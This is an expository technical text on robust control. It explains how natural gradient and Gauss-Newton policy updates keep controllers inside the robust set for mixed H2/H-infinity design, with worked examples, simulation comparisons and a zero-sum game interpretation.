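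The two conditions are easier to understand if xᵀPx stands for energy stored in the state x. Under gain L and disturbance w, the next state is (A − BL)x + Dw. Consider the energy stored there, minus γ² times the energy of w. The disturbance condition ensures that this difference has a finite maximum over all w, and the maximum is xᵀ(A − BL)ᵀP̃(A − BL)x. The energy condition then gives, for every nonzero state and every disturbance,

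stored energy after the step + |z|² < stored energy before the step + γ²|w|².

If the system starts at rest and we add up these inequalities over time, all the stored energies cancel except the last, which is not negative. The total output energy is therefore at most γ² times the total disturbance energy, so the norm is at most γ. Because the condition is strict, the norm is below γ. Without a disturbance, the stored energy falls at every step, so the gain is also stabilizing.

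A single matrix P is therefore enough to prove both properties of a robust gain. To show that K′ is robust, we only need to find some P that satisfies both conditions for K′, without first solving the Riccati equation for the new gain.

### Trying the old cost matrix on the new gain

Zhang and colleagues start with the matrix at hand, P_K. It satisfies the disturbance condition, which does not involve the gain at all. For the energy condition, write F(L) for its left side with P = P_K. At the old gain, F(K) = 0, because that is the Riccati equation for K. At any other gain L,

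F(L) = (L − K)ᵀE_K + E_Kᵀ(L − K) + (L − K)ᵀG_K(L − K).

This is a quadratic expression in L, and completing the square gives

F(L) = (L − K⁺)ᵀG_K(L − K⁺) − E_KᵀG_K⁻¹E_K, where K⁺ = K − G_K⁻¹E_K.

A full Gauss-Newton step (η = 1/2) gives the gain K⁺. At L = K⁺ the squared term vanishes, leaving F(K⁺) = −E_KᵀG_K⁻¹E_K, which has no positive eigenvalue. The old cost matrix therefore satisfies the energy condition for the new gain, though the inequality may not be strict.

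The gains L with F(L) ⪯ 0 form a convex region centred on K⁺, with the old gain K on its boundary. In the one-dimensional system, K = 1.4 is one of the starting gains for which the level-set argument fails. Its cost matrix is 4.25, and F is at most zero for gains between 0.379 and 1.4. The robust set contains this interval, since it runs from 0.354 to 1.421. The full Gauss-Newton step moves the gain to the middle of this interval, K ≈ 0.889, where the norm is 1.50.

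Shorter or longer Gauss-Newton steps move along the line through K and K⁺, and for them

F(K′) = −4η(1 − η)E_KᵀG_K⁻¹E_K.

This is most negative at η = 1/2 and returns to zero at η = 1, on the far side of the region. For the natural gradient, the same substitution gives

F(K′) = −4ηE_KᵀE_K + 4η²E_KᵀG_K E_K.

The quadratic term could outweigh the linear one if η were large. With η ≤ 1/(2‖G_K‖), the quadratic term offsets at most half of the linear term, so F(K′) ⪯ −2ηE_KᵀE_K. The theorem limits the step size to ensure this.

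The survey informally describes both methods as somehow using the information in P_K to avoid directions that may lead out of the set. More precisely, P_K determines a safe region around K⁺ before the step, and both updates stay within it.

The same test shows why the proof does not carry over to the ordinary gradient. For small η, the dominant part of F(K′) is then

−2η(Δ_K E_KᵀE_K + E_KᵀE_KΔ_K).

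Δ_K and E_KᵀE_K have no negative eigenvalues, but the sum in the brackets can have one. For example, if Δ_K is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, and all four entries of E_KᵀE_K are 1, the sum has rows (2, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.2). Its determinant is −0.81, so one eigenvalue is negative, and F(K′) is positive in some state direction however small the step is. The old cost matrix then no longer certifies the new gain, but some other P might, so this does not prove that the step leaves the robust set. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a constant step size can make the ordinary update safe in general, though the update leaves the set in one of their simulations.

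### Making the inequality strict

With a non-strict inequality, the norm of K′ could equal γ. Such a gain is outside the robust set, so the next step could not start from it. The proof does have this gap, because F(K⁺) is zero in every state direction x with E_K x = 0, and such directions always exist when the system has more states than controls.

Zhang and colleagues close it by replacing P_K with P = P_K + αP̄, where α is a small positive number and P̄ solves the Lyapunov equation

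M_KᵀP̄M_K − P̄ = −I.

A positive definite solution P̄ exists because M_K is stable, which is part of the certificate for the old gain. This is where the proof needs K to be strictly robust, because at the edge of the set M_K is no longer stable and such a P̄ may not exist.

In the energy condition for K′, the change in P would lower the left side from 0 to −αI if the gain stayed at K, up to terms much smaller than α. Moving the gain from K to K⁺ can raise the left side again, but only by a term of order α², because K⁺ is the best one-step gain for P_K and so nearly the best for P. When α is small enough, −αI dominates and the inequality is strict in every direction. The disturbance condition already held strictly, so it still holds after a small change.

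In the one-dimensional system at K = 0.40, M_K is 0.797 and P̄ is 2.74. With α = 0.1, the left side of the energy condition falls from 0 to −0.093 at the old gain. At the new gain, K⁺ ≈ 0.747, it falls from −0.476 to −0.717.

The proof for the natural gradient is slightly longer because its step does not end at the best one-step gain. The change in P therefore produces cross terms of order α whose sign is unknown. The step limit leaves part of the −2ηE_KᵀE_K term unused, and the proof uses that part to absorb the cross terms through the inequality 2αab ≤ a² + α²b². The remainder is again of order α², too small to cancel −αI.

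Convexity completes the proof for Gauss-Newton steps shorter than 1/2. The same P satisfies the energy condition at K and K⁺. For a fixed P, the left side of the condition is convex in the gain, so P also satisfies the condition at every gain on the line segment between K and K⁺. This is consistent with the robust set being nonconvex, since two robust gains do not always share a P. In the earlier three-state example, the midpoint of the two robust gains is not robust, so no single P can certify both.

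*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) proves a counterpart for tasks of fixed length. It describes the intuition there as more explicit, since the infinite-horizon proof needs carefully designed matrix inequalities. It allows Gauss-Newton step sizes η up to 1 for preserving robustness and up to 1/2 for convergence. The formula −4η(1 − η) suggests a reason for the two limits. Up to η = 1, the old cost matrix still satisfies the non-strict condition, but beyond η = 1/2, a longer step brings less improvement. The paper mainly studies learning with noisy gradient estimates, which need further safeguards.

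### The cost matrix never increases

Once K′ is known to be robust, P_K′ exists and one can compare it with P_K. For LQR there is an exact formula for the difference. The Riccati equation of mixed design is nonlinear, and Zhang and colleagues obtained an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound is

P_K′ − P_K ⪯ Σₜ (M_K′ᵀ)ᵗ F(K′) M_K′ᵗ.

F(K′) is the change in cost from using the new gain for one step while still valuing the next state with P_K, and the sum adds up these changes over all later steps. Under either update, F(K′) has no positive eigenvalue, so neither does the sum. Therefore P_K′ ⪯ P_K, meaning that xᵀP_K′x is at most xᵀP_K x for every state x. For the step from K = 0.40 to 0.747 in the one-dimensional system, the bound guarantees a drop of at least 0.527, and the actual drop is 0.531.

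Under the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates, the worst-case cost falls or stays the same from every state. This is stronger than a decrease in J(K), which condenses the cost matrix into one number and can fall even when the cost from some state rises. The optimal gain, when one exists, has the smallest cost matrix of all robust gains under the same state-by-state comparison, so it minimizes all three of the usual mixed design costs.

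Because P_K decreases monotonically, G_K shrinks too, so the natural gradient can use the step limit calculated at the starting gain for the entire run. For the same reason, the slack in the disturbance condition, γ²I − DᵀP_K D, never gets smaller.

The stored-energy argument also limits how much disturbances are amplified when a machine runs while its controller is learning. The norm bound for each gain assumes that gain is held fixed, and switching between individually safe gains can in general amplify disturbances. While the controller uses K, the energy xᵀP_K x obeys the inequality above in its non-strict form. When the controller switches to K′, the stored energy cannot increase, because P_K′ ⪯ P_K. Adding the inequalities across all the switches shows that, starting from rest, the total output energy is at most γ² times the disturbance energy.

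However, showing that the cost matrix P_K decreases would not be enough to prove the theorem. P_K is 4.25 at K = 1.4 and 3.18 at the left edge of the robust set, so a run could approach that edge while P_K falls. The bound on P_K′ − P_K also assumes that K′ is already in the set, so the proof must first use the certificate to show that K′ is robust, and monotonicity then follows.

### How fast the gains converge

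Staying in the robust set would be of little use if the gains stopped short of the optimum. Zhang and colleagues showed that both updates converge to the optimal gain from any robust start. With the natural gradient, each step lowers P_K by at least 2ηE_KᵀE_K. The total of all these decreases cannot exceed the distance between the first cost matrix and the limit P_∞. Adding them over N steps and dividing by N gives

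average of ‖E_K‖² ≤ (Tr P_K₀ − Tr P_∞) / (2ηN),

where ‖E_K‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For Gauss-Newton, the right side has the largest singular value of G_K₀ as an additional factor. The average is thus of order 1/N, so a run ten times as long has a bound ten times as small.

This rate is slow but usual for reaching a stationary point (a point where the slope is zero) of a general nonconvex cost. For LQR, Fazel and colleagues proved a linear rate from any stabilizing start, meaning the excess cost shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Their proof relies on gradient dominance, which means the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. The slope is therefore always steep at a gain that is far from optimal. For mixed design, Zhang and colleagues could establish gradient dominance only near the optimum. Their constant is a sum over time that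 involves the optimal gain and the cost matrix of the current gain, and they could guarantee that it is finite only when the two gains are close.

Near the optimum, both updates converge linearly if DDᵀ is positive definite, that is, if disturbances push the state in every direction. Otherwise, P_K could decrease in a direction that does not affect the cost. Risk-sensitive control meets this condition because its noise covariance is positive definite. Gauss-Newton with η = 1/2 converges quadratically, meaning each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one.

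The convergence theorem requires no such condition on the disturbances, which gives the two updates another advantage over the ordinary gradient. If disturbances never reach some part of the state, Δ_K can have a zero eigenvalue. The slope 2E_KΔ_K can then be zero even where E_K is not, and the ordinary gradient stops there although a better gain exists. The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates stop only where E_K = 0, which is the optimum. Zhang and colleagues call this another implication of implicit regularization. It is closer to the machine-learning sense of the term and is separate from keeping the gains robust.

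Researchers are still studying the optimization landscape behind these results. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) examines whether the problem has spurious (non-optimal) stationary points, and whether a convex problem with additional variables can certify that a stationary gain is globally optimal.

### A run on the one-dimensional system

With γ = 3, the full Gauss-Newton step on this system simplifies to K′ = 9P_K/(9 + 8P_K). The table shows repeated steps starting from K = 0.40. The last column is again the reciprocal of the norm.

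| Step | Gain K | P_K | Mixed design cost | H-infinity norm | Model error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 2.222 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.747 | 1.691 | 1.87 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.676 | 1.673 | 1.85 | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.673 | 1.673 | 1.85 | 1.79 | 0.56 |

The optimum is K ≈ 0.6726. The distance to it starts at 0.27 and falls to 0.074, 0.0030 and 0.000005 over three steps. After the first step, each new distance is a little more than half the square of the previous one, as expected with quadratic convergence.

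With a constant step size η = 0.127, the largest allowed at the starting gain, the natural gradient method takes the same first step as Gauss-Newton, because in one dimension the longest permitted natural gradient step equals the full Gauss-Newton step. The gain then moves to 0.691, 0.677 and 0.674. Near the optimum, each step leaves about 23% of the previous distance, so convergence is linear.

Gauss-Newton works equally well from the difficult start at K = 1.4, moving to 0.889, 0.695 and then 0.673, with norms of 1.50, 1.75 and 1.79. P_K lies between 1.67 and 5.21 on the whole robust set, so by the formula for K′, the next gain from any robust start is between 0.673 and 0.925. Gains in that range have norms below 1.8, far under the required 3. The theorem is therefore quite conservative for full steps in this example, but with very short steps, a gain that starts near the edge stays there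 for some time.

P_K and the cost fall at every step in the table, but the norm drops from 2.69 to 1.67 and then rises to 1.79, which the theorem allows. The first step overshoots the optimum and lands closer to K = 1, the gain with the lowest norm. The later steps lower the cost but lose some of that robustness. P_K can fall while the norm rises because P_K measures the worst case with a fixed penalty of γ² = 9 per unit of disturbance energy, not the norm itself.

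The updates therefore preserve the chosen bound but may lose some of the best margin reached during the iterations. An engineer who wants to keep the second gain's margin could lower γ to 1.7 after reaching it, since that gain's norm of 1.67 satisfies the tighter bound. But γ appears in the cost, so lowering it also moves the optimum to K ≈ 0.83, where the norm is 1.56 and the average cost is 1.74 instead of 1.63.

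### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues regard the need for a robust starting gain as inherent to local search methods, like the need for a stabilizing start in LQR. Every stabilizing gain satisfies some bound, so an engineer can set γ slightly above the H-infinity norm of the controller already in use, and training will keep the norm below γ. If the application requires a smaller γ, a separate search has to find the starting gain. One way is to start from a stabilizing gain and minimize the H-infinity norm until it falls below γ.

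The engineer needs to know the nominal model to calculate the steps, because A, B and D appear in the Riccati equation and A and B appear again in the updates. The guarantee covers errors in this model up to the size that γ allows.

The proof assumes exact gradients and uses the exact P_K. An error in E_K moves the next gain away from the one that P_K certifies, and near the edge of the robust set even a small error may push the gain outside it. The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates are also harder to estimate from trial runs than the ordinary gradient. Zhang and colleagues knew of no way to estimate Δ_K from recorded trajectories and proposed obtaining the natural gradient through an equivalent game.

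The theorem assumes that the controller measures the full state, so it does not cover controllers that estimate the state and therefore have internal dynamics, such as Doyle's LQG controller. Zhang and colleagues suggested studying these controllers in future work. They expected the analysis to be harder because the shape of the cost depends on how many internal states the controller has.

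## What simulations show, and where ordinary gradient descent fails

Zhang and colleagues tested their updates on six numerical examples. For the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton, the theorem guarantees that short enough steps keep the controller in the robust set, so the simulations mainly show how fast the two methods are. The simulations matter more for the ordinary gradient, because it has no such theorem.

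### A start just inside the bound

Case 1 has three states and three controls, and disturbances act equally strongly in every direction. Zhang and colleagues drew each entry of the starting gain at random between −0.25 and 0.25 and made sure it stabilized the system. They then set the bound γ to 1.00001 times the system's H-infinity norm under that gain. This gave γ = 15.45, so the norm started only about 0.00015 below the bound. The step sizes were 10⁻⁷ for the ordinary gradient, 10⁻⁴ for the natural gradient, and both 0.01 and 0.5 for Gauss-Newton.

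The natural gradient and both Gauss-Newton runs kept the norm below 15.45 throughout and converged. Gauss-Newton with η = 0.5 converged faster than linearly. The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton with the smaller step size converged slowly at first and linearly later, as the theory predicts.

The paper contradicts itself about the ordinary gradient. It first reports that all four runs converged and stayed below the bound, but two paragraphs later it says the ordinary gradient violated the bound and failed to converge, even with a step size of 10⁻⁷. The plot's caption lists the ordinary gradient at that same step size among the four runs. The two statements may describe different starting gains, but the paper does not mention a second start. It also reports that the ordinary gradient converged in several other examples. Case 1 is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary gradient leaves the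 robust set, and a calculation on the one-dimensional system is more convincing.

### An infinite slope at a finite cost

In the one-dimensional system with γ = 3, the formula for P_K contains the square root of a discriminant that reaches zero at the edge of the robust set. A square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the cost is finite at the edge but its slope is infinite. At a small distance d inside the left edge, the cost is roughly 3.93 − 8.9√d and its slope is roughly −4.4/√d. Moving the gain a hundred times closer to the edge makes the slope about ten times as steep.

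The table shows one step from each of four starting gains near the left edge. The last is as close to its bound, in relative terms, as the starting gain in Case 1.

| Start K | Norm | Slope of the cost | Ordinary step, η = 0.01 | Ordinary step, η = 0.001 | Full Gauss-Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 2.69 | −10.0 | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.747 |
| 0.360 | 2.95 | −42.8 | 0.788 | 0.403 | 0.799 |
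| 0.354 | 2.997 | −196 | 2.32 (unstable) | 0.550 | 0.823 |
| 0.35356 | 2.99997 | −2,210 | 22.5 (unstable) | 2.56 (unstable) | 0.830 |

All of these steps move away from the nearby edge and toward the optimum at K ≈ 0.67, but some fail because they are too long. From K = 0.354, the ordinary gradient step with η = 0.01 crosses the entire robust set and ends beyond K = 2, where the system is unstable. Reducing η to 0.001 prevents the failure from this starting point but not from the next one.

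The same happens with gradient descent at any fixed step size, even in this simple system. A step overshoots the whole set if it starts within about 17η² of the left edge, so a smaller η shrinks the unsafe strip but never removes it. Gauss-Newton with η = 1/2 is safe from every robust start.

A step size chosen for one particular starting gain can work. The curvature of the cost has a finite maximum between that start and the optimum, and if η is below the reciprocal of this maximum, the gain moves toward the optimum without passing it. But choosing such an η requires knowing the curvature, and the cost is a poor guide to it. The gains K = 0.354 and K = 1.3 have similar costs, 3.74 and 3.83, but the slope is −196 at the first and 10.6 at the second. In LQR, by contrast, the cost of the initial gain is enough to choose a safe step.

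With several states, the ordinary gradient also has a problem with direction. Δ_K multiplies E_K from the right, so it rescales the controller's response to each direction of the state. Near the edge, Δ_K usually becomes large in only one or two directions, where the state barely decays under the worst disturbance. Suppose Δ_K is diagonal with entries 1,000 and 1. The step then changes almost entirely the response to the first state. An η small enough for that response can be a thousand times too small for the other, which hardly changes. The step sizes in Case 1 are consistent with this, since the ordinary gradient's was a thousand times smaller than the natural gradient's.

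The one-dimensional example partly answers the question that Zhang and colleagues left open. It rules out a constant step size that works for every starting point, but not one that depends on the starting point. In one dimension, such a step size exists because the gain only has to move along an interval. In several dimensions, the path can bend through a nonconvex set, so this argument no longer applies.

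### Stationary points that the ordinary gradient cannot leave

Case 2 shows the ordinary gradient's other weakness, that it can stop short of the optimum if disturbances never reach part of the state. The system has two states and two controls, with γ = 10:

next x₁ = 2x₁ + u₁ + w₁, next x₂ = 0,

step cost = (x₁ + 2x₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

From the second time step on, x₂ is zero whatever the controller does. The second control has no effect on the state and only adds cost. The first column of the gain matrix K holds the responses to x₁, and the second holds the responses to x₂. The only nonzero entry in the best K is the response of u₁ to x₁. Zhang and colleagues give its value as 1.6186, but solving their equations with γ = 10 gives 1.6335. Their figure is close to 1.618, the optimum without a robustness bound.

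Disturbances never reach x₂, so every entry of Δ_K is zero except the first. The product E_KΔ_K then has a second column of zeros, and ordinary gradient descent never changes the response to x₂. Once the first column is right, the gradient is zero whatever the second column contains, so there are infinitely many stationary points.

The natural gradient does correct the second column. With this experiment's step size of 0.01, it shrinks the response of u₂ to x₂ by 2% per step. A full Gauss-Newton step sets the entire second column to zero.

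Zhang and colleagues ran the methods from 50 random robust starts. The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton methods reached the best gain every time, while the ordinary gradient could end at other stationary points, depending on the start. In fact, the equations imply that the ordinary gradient fails to reach the best gain from every start whose second column is nonzero.

In Case 2, the stationary points that Zhang and colleagues describe as bad local minima do little harm. Since x₂ stays at zero, the second column affects neither the average cost nor the H-infinity norm. The logarithmic cost J is also the same at all the stationary points. They are worse only in P_K, which also includes the cost of starting from a nonzero x₂. A machine that always starts with x₂ = 0 would run equally well with any of them.

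The loss could be greater in other systems. Suppose the control can push the state in a direction that disturbances alone never reach, and doing so would lower the average cost if the controller then responded well. If the controller responds badly there, pushing the state that way would raise the cost instead. The ordinary gradient cannot improve the response because the state never moves in that direction, so the controller may keep avoiding it and be left with a higher average cost.

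### Comparison with existing solvers

In the remaining four examples, Zhang and colleagues compared the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates with two existing programs, HIFOO and the Matlab function h2hinfsyn. HIFOO, a nonsmooth optimization package, improves a controller by local search. h2hinfsyn solves a convex problem with the requirements written as linear matrix inequalities. Both programs handle only continuous-time systems, so the comparison used the continuous-time versions of the two updates.

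Case 3 has three states, and the lowest norm any gain can achieve is about 0.53. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The two updates reached the same norms, and the last column gives the runtime of the natural gradient.

| γ | H2 norm: HIFOO / updates | H-infinity norm: HIFOO / updates | HIFOO's excess over γ | Seconds: HIFOO / natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 / 0.98 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 0 | 0.46 / 0.08 |
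| 3 | 1.43 / 0.98 | 1.89 / 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.72 / 1.00 | 2.87 / 0.81 | 1.87 | 1.79 / 4.72 |

The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton never violated the bound. With γ = 3, HIFOO reached a norm of 3.44 during optimization but ended below the bound. With γ = 1, even its final norm averaged 2.87, which exceeds the bound.

HIFOO minimizes the H2 norm itself, while the two updates minimize an upper bound on its square. HIFOO did worse on the H2 norm in all three tests, even though minimizing it directly should favor HIFOO on that measure. For γ = 5, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to HIFOO stopping at a local minimum.

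With γ = 1, the two updates were slower than HIFOO because they needed a robust starting gain. Zhang and colleagues found one by drawing entries at random between −1 and 1 until the gain met the bound, and this search took over 90% of the total runtime. HIFOO has its own method for finding a starting gain. In the comparison with h2hinfsyn, which excluded the search time, all the methods found nearly the same controllers, and h2hinfsyn took about four times as long.

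Cases 4 to 6 are much larger. The table gives average runtimes in seconds over ten runs.

| Size of the gain | HIFOO | h2hinfsyn | Natural gradient | Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 0.37 | 95.3 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| 60 × 60 | 18.4 | no solution after 7,200 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90 × 90 | 241 | no solution after 14,400 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The speed advantage over HIFOO grows from a factor of about 8 to almost 300. But these runs do not test robustness, because the starting gain K = 0 already met the bounds of 10, 15 and 20, with norms of 3.4, 13.0 and 15.5. The final norms were between 0.09 and 0.14, roughly a hundred times smaller than the bounds. No method violated a bound, and all those that finished found almost the same gain.

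The stopping rule also favored the two updates. They stopped once their cost was within 10⁻⁶ of the optimum, which requires knowing the optimal cost in advance. HIFOO used its own stopping criteria, although Zhang and colleagues did switch on its fast setting.

*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, by a separate group, repeated the comparison on problems adapted from Cases 4 to 6. For the 90 × 90 problem, full Gauss-Newton steps took 0.46 seconds and HIFOO took 221, which is close to the original result. Another convex solver, MOSEK, found the optimum in 143 seconds, so convex methods can handle a problem of this size even though h2hinfsyn failed. Solving a single Riccati equation for the optimal gain was fastest, at 0.05 seconds. An engineer who knows the model and wants only the final controller therefore has little reason to use the iterative methods.

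The same paper includes a harder test of robustness. In a problem with a 3 × 3 gain, the lowest achievable norm was about 5.24, and the LQR optimum had a norm of about 9.26. With the bound set at 6, full Gauss-Newton steps converged to the optimum, whose norm was 5.93. HIFOO returned no usable result.

### Later results on the landscape

*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* shows that, in continuous time, every stationary point is globally optimal if disturbances push the state in every direction and the output in the robustness bound penalizes every direction of state and control. If the same output also defines the cost, as in the problem that Zhang and colleagues studied, there is exactly one stationary point. Case 2 does not meet the condition on disturbances, so this result does not rule out the ordinary gradient stopping at a gain that is not optimal.

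The proof uses extended convex lifting, a method from *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024). It adds variables until a nonconvex problem becomes convex. For mixed design, the steps are:

1. Add a positive definite matrix S that certifies the norm bound, and a number c that is at least as large as the resulting cost.
2. Replace the gain K by the product Y = KS. The conditions on c, S and Y then describe a convex set, and K = YS⁻¹ recovers the gain.
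3. From any gain that is not optimal, draw a straight line through the convex set to a point with a lower c. Along this line, c falls at a constant rate.
4. Translate the line back into gains. It becomes a curve along which the cost starts to fall immediately, so the slope at the first gain cannot be zero.

In step 3, the line has to start at the current gain with c equal to its exact cost. The 1991 reformulation by Khargonekar and Rotea used strict inequalities, which exclude this point, although they give the same optimal cost. The 2026 proof uses non-strict inequalities so that the argument covers every robust gain.

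This result removes one objection to the ordinary gradient, but a step can still overshoot. The result shows where the slope is zero but not where a step of finite length ends, which an engineer also needs to know. The same paper confirms this difficulty by showing that, under its assumptions, the continuous-time cost stays finite at every finite gain on the edge of the robust set and goes to infinity only when the gain does.

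The status of the ordinary gradient seems unchanged since 2021. The 2022 survey, *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, states the guarantee only for the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton. *Convergence of policy gradient methods for finite-horizon exploratory linear-quadratic control problems* (2022) raises the same question for continuous-time tasks of fixed length, where the controller adds random exploration to its commands. In these tasks, the cost is not coercive even without a robustness bound. A rescaled natural gradient preserves the required limits on the controller, but the paper says it is unclear whether the ordinary gradient does. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* also gives no guarantee for the ordinary gradient, and it lists scalable algorithms with provable guarantees among the open problems.

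Gauss-Newton can also lose its guarantee when engineers measure performance on one output and robustness on another, for example to minimize fuel use while limiting vibration. The 2026 paper adapted full Gauss-Newton steps to this case and tried them on its 3 × 3 problem. With a bound of 18, they converged and every gain stayed robust. With a bound of 14, the gains stayed robust but cycled without converging, and with a bound of 6, they left the robust set. A convex solver found a robust optimum in all three cases. The paper conjectures that the adapted method converges when the bound is loose enough, but does not prove it.

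With two outputs, the robust set may not contain an optimum. The paper's example is a stable one-dimensional system in which the performance cost counts only control effort. The controller that minimizes this cost applies no control and gives a norm of exactly 1. If the engineer requires a norm below 1, the cost keeps falling up to the edge of the robust set, so a method that minimizes it ends up with no margin.

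### Finding a robust start

The random search in Case 3 was slow even with only nine entries in the gain. Minimizing the H-infinity norm from a stabilizing gain is more systematic, but it works only if the search cannot stall before the norm falls below γ, which is harder to show because the norm has kinks. A gain is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the slopes around it is zero, as happens at the kink K = 1 in the one-dimensional system.

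*Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* proves that every Clarke stationary point of this problem is a global minimum. A search that converges to such points therefore reaches the lowest possible norm. If any gain has a norm strictly below γ, the search passes below γ on the way, and the engineer can then stop it and switch to the natural gradient or Gauss-Newton.

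For example, K = 0.2 stabilizes the one-dimensional system but has a norm of 5.10, so it is not robust for γ = 3. The slope of the norm there is about −24.5, so one gradient descent step on the norm with step size 0.01 gives K ≈ 0.445. The norm at that gain is 2.46, so mixed design can begin from it.

Research on this first stage continues. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) analyzes methods that use only values of the objective, not its slopes, and shows that the H-infinity norm satisfies the assumptions of that analysis. Such methods could help when the engineer has no model from which to calculate slopes.

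The guarantee is weaker for controllers that do not measure the full state and have internal states of their own. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* shows that a Clarke stationary controller of this kind is globally optimal if it is non-degenerate, meaning it has a certificate matrix in which the block linking the system's states to the controller's is invertible. The theorem does not cover degenerate controllers, so a search that stops at one may be far from the lowest norm.

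## Zero-sum games: the disturbance as an opponent

Natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps depend on the cost matrix P_K, which an engineer can calculate from a model but cannot measure directly. Game theory gives another way to obtain the same steps. It treats the disturbance as a second player that chooses its own gain to maximize the cost. The controller that does best against this opponent is the mixed design optimum. Training against the opponent also preserves robustness if the two players update in the right order and the controller starts robust. Otherwise, even very small steps can make the system unstable.

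### The game

In a zero-sum linear quadratic game, both players act on the same system, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ. The controller chooses u and the opponent chooses w. The system starts from a random state x₀, and the stake is the total

Σₜ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ − γ²wₜᵀwₜ),

which the controller minimizes and the opponent maximizes. The last term charges the opponent γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can improve the result by changing only their own strategy.

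*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) recalls the classical result that, if the game has a unique equilibrium for every starting state, the linear strategies u = −Kx and w = −Lx attain it. The players therefore don't need strategies that depend on the whole history, and training can search over the two matrices K and L. The equilibrium controller also minimizes the worst-case total over disturbances that depend nonlinearly on the state.

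When both gains are fixed and ρ(A − BK − DL) < 1, the total from state x is xᵀP_{K,L}x, where

P_{K,L} = Q + KᵀRK − γ²LᵀL + (A − BK − DL)ᵀP_{K,L}(A − BK − DL).

This is a Lyapunov equation, as in LQR. The Riccati equation of mixed design appears once the opponent plays well.

### The opponent's best reply

Suppose K is fixed and xᵀPx is the total still to come from state x. The opponent's best w then maximizes

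−γ²wᵀw + ((A − BK)x + Dw)ᵀP((A − BK)x + Dw).

The stored-energy argument used the same maximization. When the disturbance condition holds, the maximum is xᵀ(A − BK)ᵀP̃(A − BK)x, and the opponent reaches it with

w = (γ²I − DᵀPD)⁻¹DᵀP(A − BK)x.

Adding the cost of the present step, xᵀ(Q + KᵀRK)x, gives the Riccati equation of mixed design, so P_K is the cost matrix of gain K when the opponent replies as well as possible. The gain of that reply is

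L(K) = −(γ²I − DᵀP_K D)⁻¹DᵀP_K(A − BK).

Under this reply, the closed-loop matrix A − BK − DL(K) equals M_K, the matrix that the bounded real lemma requires to be stable. In the one-dimensional system with γ = 3, the gain K = 0.40 multiplies the state by 0.6 at every step when there is no disturbance. The opponent's best reply is w ≈ 0.197x, which raises the factor to 0.797.

The controller chooses K to minimize the average total over random starting states, Tr(P_KΣ₀), where Σ₀ is the average of x₀x₀ᵀ. Zhang and colleagues showed in their paper on mixed design that this is the simplest of the mixed design costs, with Σ₀ in place of DDᵀ. The optimal mixed design gain has the smallest cost matrix of all robust gains, so it minimizes this cost for any Σ₀ and is the controller's equilibrium gain. For γ = 3, the equilibrium of the one-dimensional game is K ≈ 0.673 and L ≈ −0.075.

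The connection is older than policy optimization. Jacobson's 1973 work on risk-sensitive control already linked the exponential cost to a game of this kind.

### What the edge of the robust set means in the game

The definition of the H-infinity norm shows why a controller has to be robust to play this game. Suppose the system starts at rest. If the norm is above γ, some disturbance produces output energy greater than γ² times its own energy, which gives the opponent a positive payoff. Doubling that disturbance quadruples the payoff, so the opponent can make it as large as they like. If the norm is below γ, every nonzero disturbance gives the opponent a negative payoff, so their best choice is to do nothing.

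In the one-dimensional system, simple arithmetic gives the edges of the robust set. With γ = 3, the opponent can choose w = Kx, which cancels the controller's action and holds the state constant. Each step then adds (1 + K²)x² to the total and subtracts a penalty of 9K²x² for the disturbance. The opponent gains when 1 + K² > 9K², that is, when K < 1/√8 ≈ 0.354, the left edge of the robust set. At K = 0.30 the net gain is 0.28x² per step, and by choosing w slightly below Kx the opponent can make the total arbitrarily large while the state still decays. At K = 0.36 the same strategy lowers the total by 0.037x² per step.

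At the right edge, the opponent makes the state change sign at every step without shrinking. This takes a disturbance of size (2 − K)|x| and benefits the opponent when 1 + K² > 9(2 − K)², which gives K > 1.421. The two strategies correspond to a constant disturbance and an alternating one. This system responds most strongly to a constant disturbance when the gain is below 1 and to an alternating one when it is above 1.

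### The double loop

The link between the game and mixed design suggests a training method with two loops. The inner loop keeps K fixed and improves L until it is close to the best reply L(K). The outer loop then takes one natural gradient step in K, and the inner loop runs again.

The slope of the total with respect to K, at a fixed L, is

∇_K C(K, L) = 2[RK − BᵀP_{K,L}(A − BK − DL)]Σ_{K,L}.

Here C(K, L) is the average total, and Σ_{K,L} is the average of xₜxₜᵀ summed over time. At the best reply, P_{K,L} is P_K and the closed-loop matrix is M_K. Since P_K M_K = P̃_K(A − BK), the bracket becomes

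RK − BᵀP̃_K(A − BK) = G_K K − BᵀP̃_K A = E_K.

The natural gradient removes Σ_{K,L}, leaving K′ = K − 2ηE_K, which is the same as the natural gradient step of mixed design. The one-step theorem therefore applies to the outer loop, which has implicit regularization under the same step limit, η ≤ 1/(2‖G_K‖).

The opponent's best reply changes with K, but we can calculate the slope with respect to K without correcting for this. At the best reply, the slope with respect to L is zero, so a small change in L has no first-order effect on the total.

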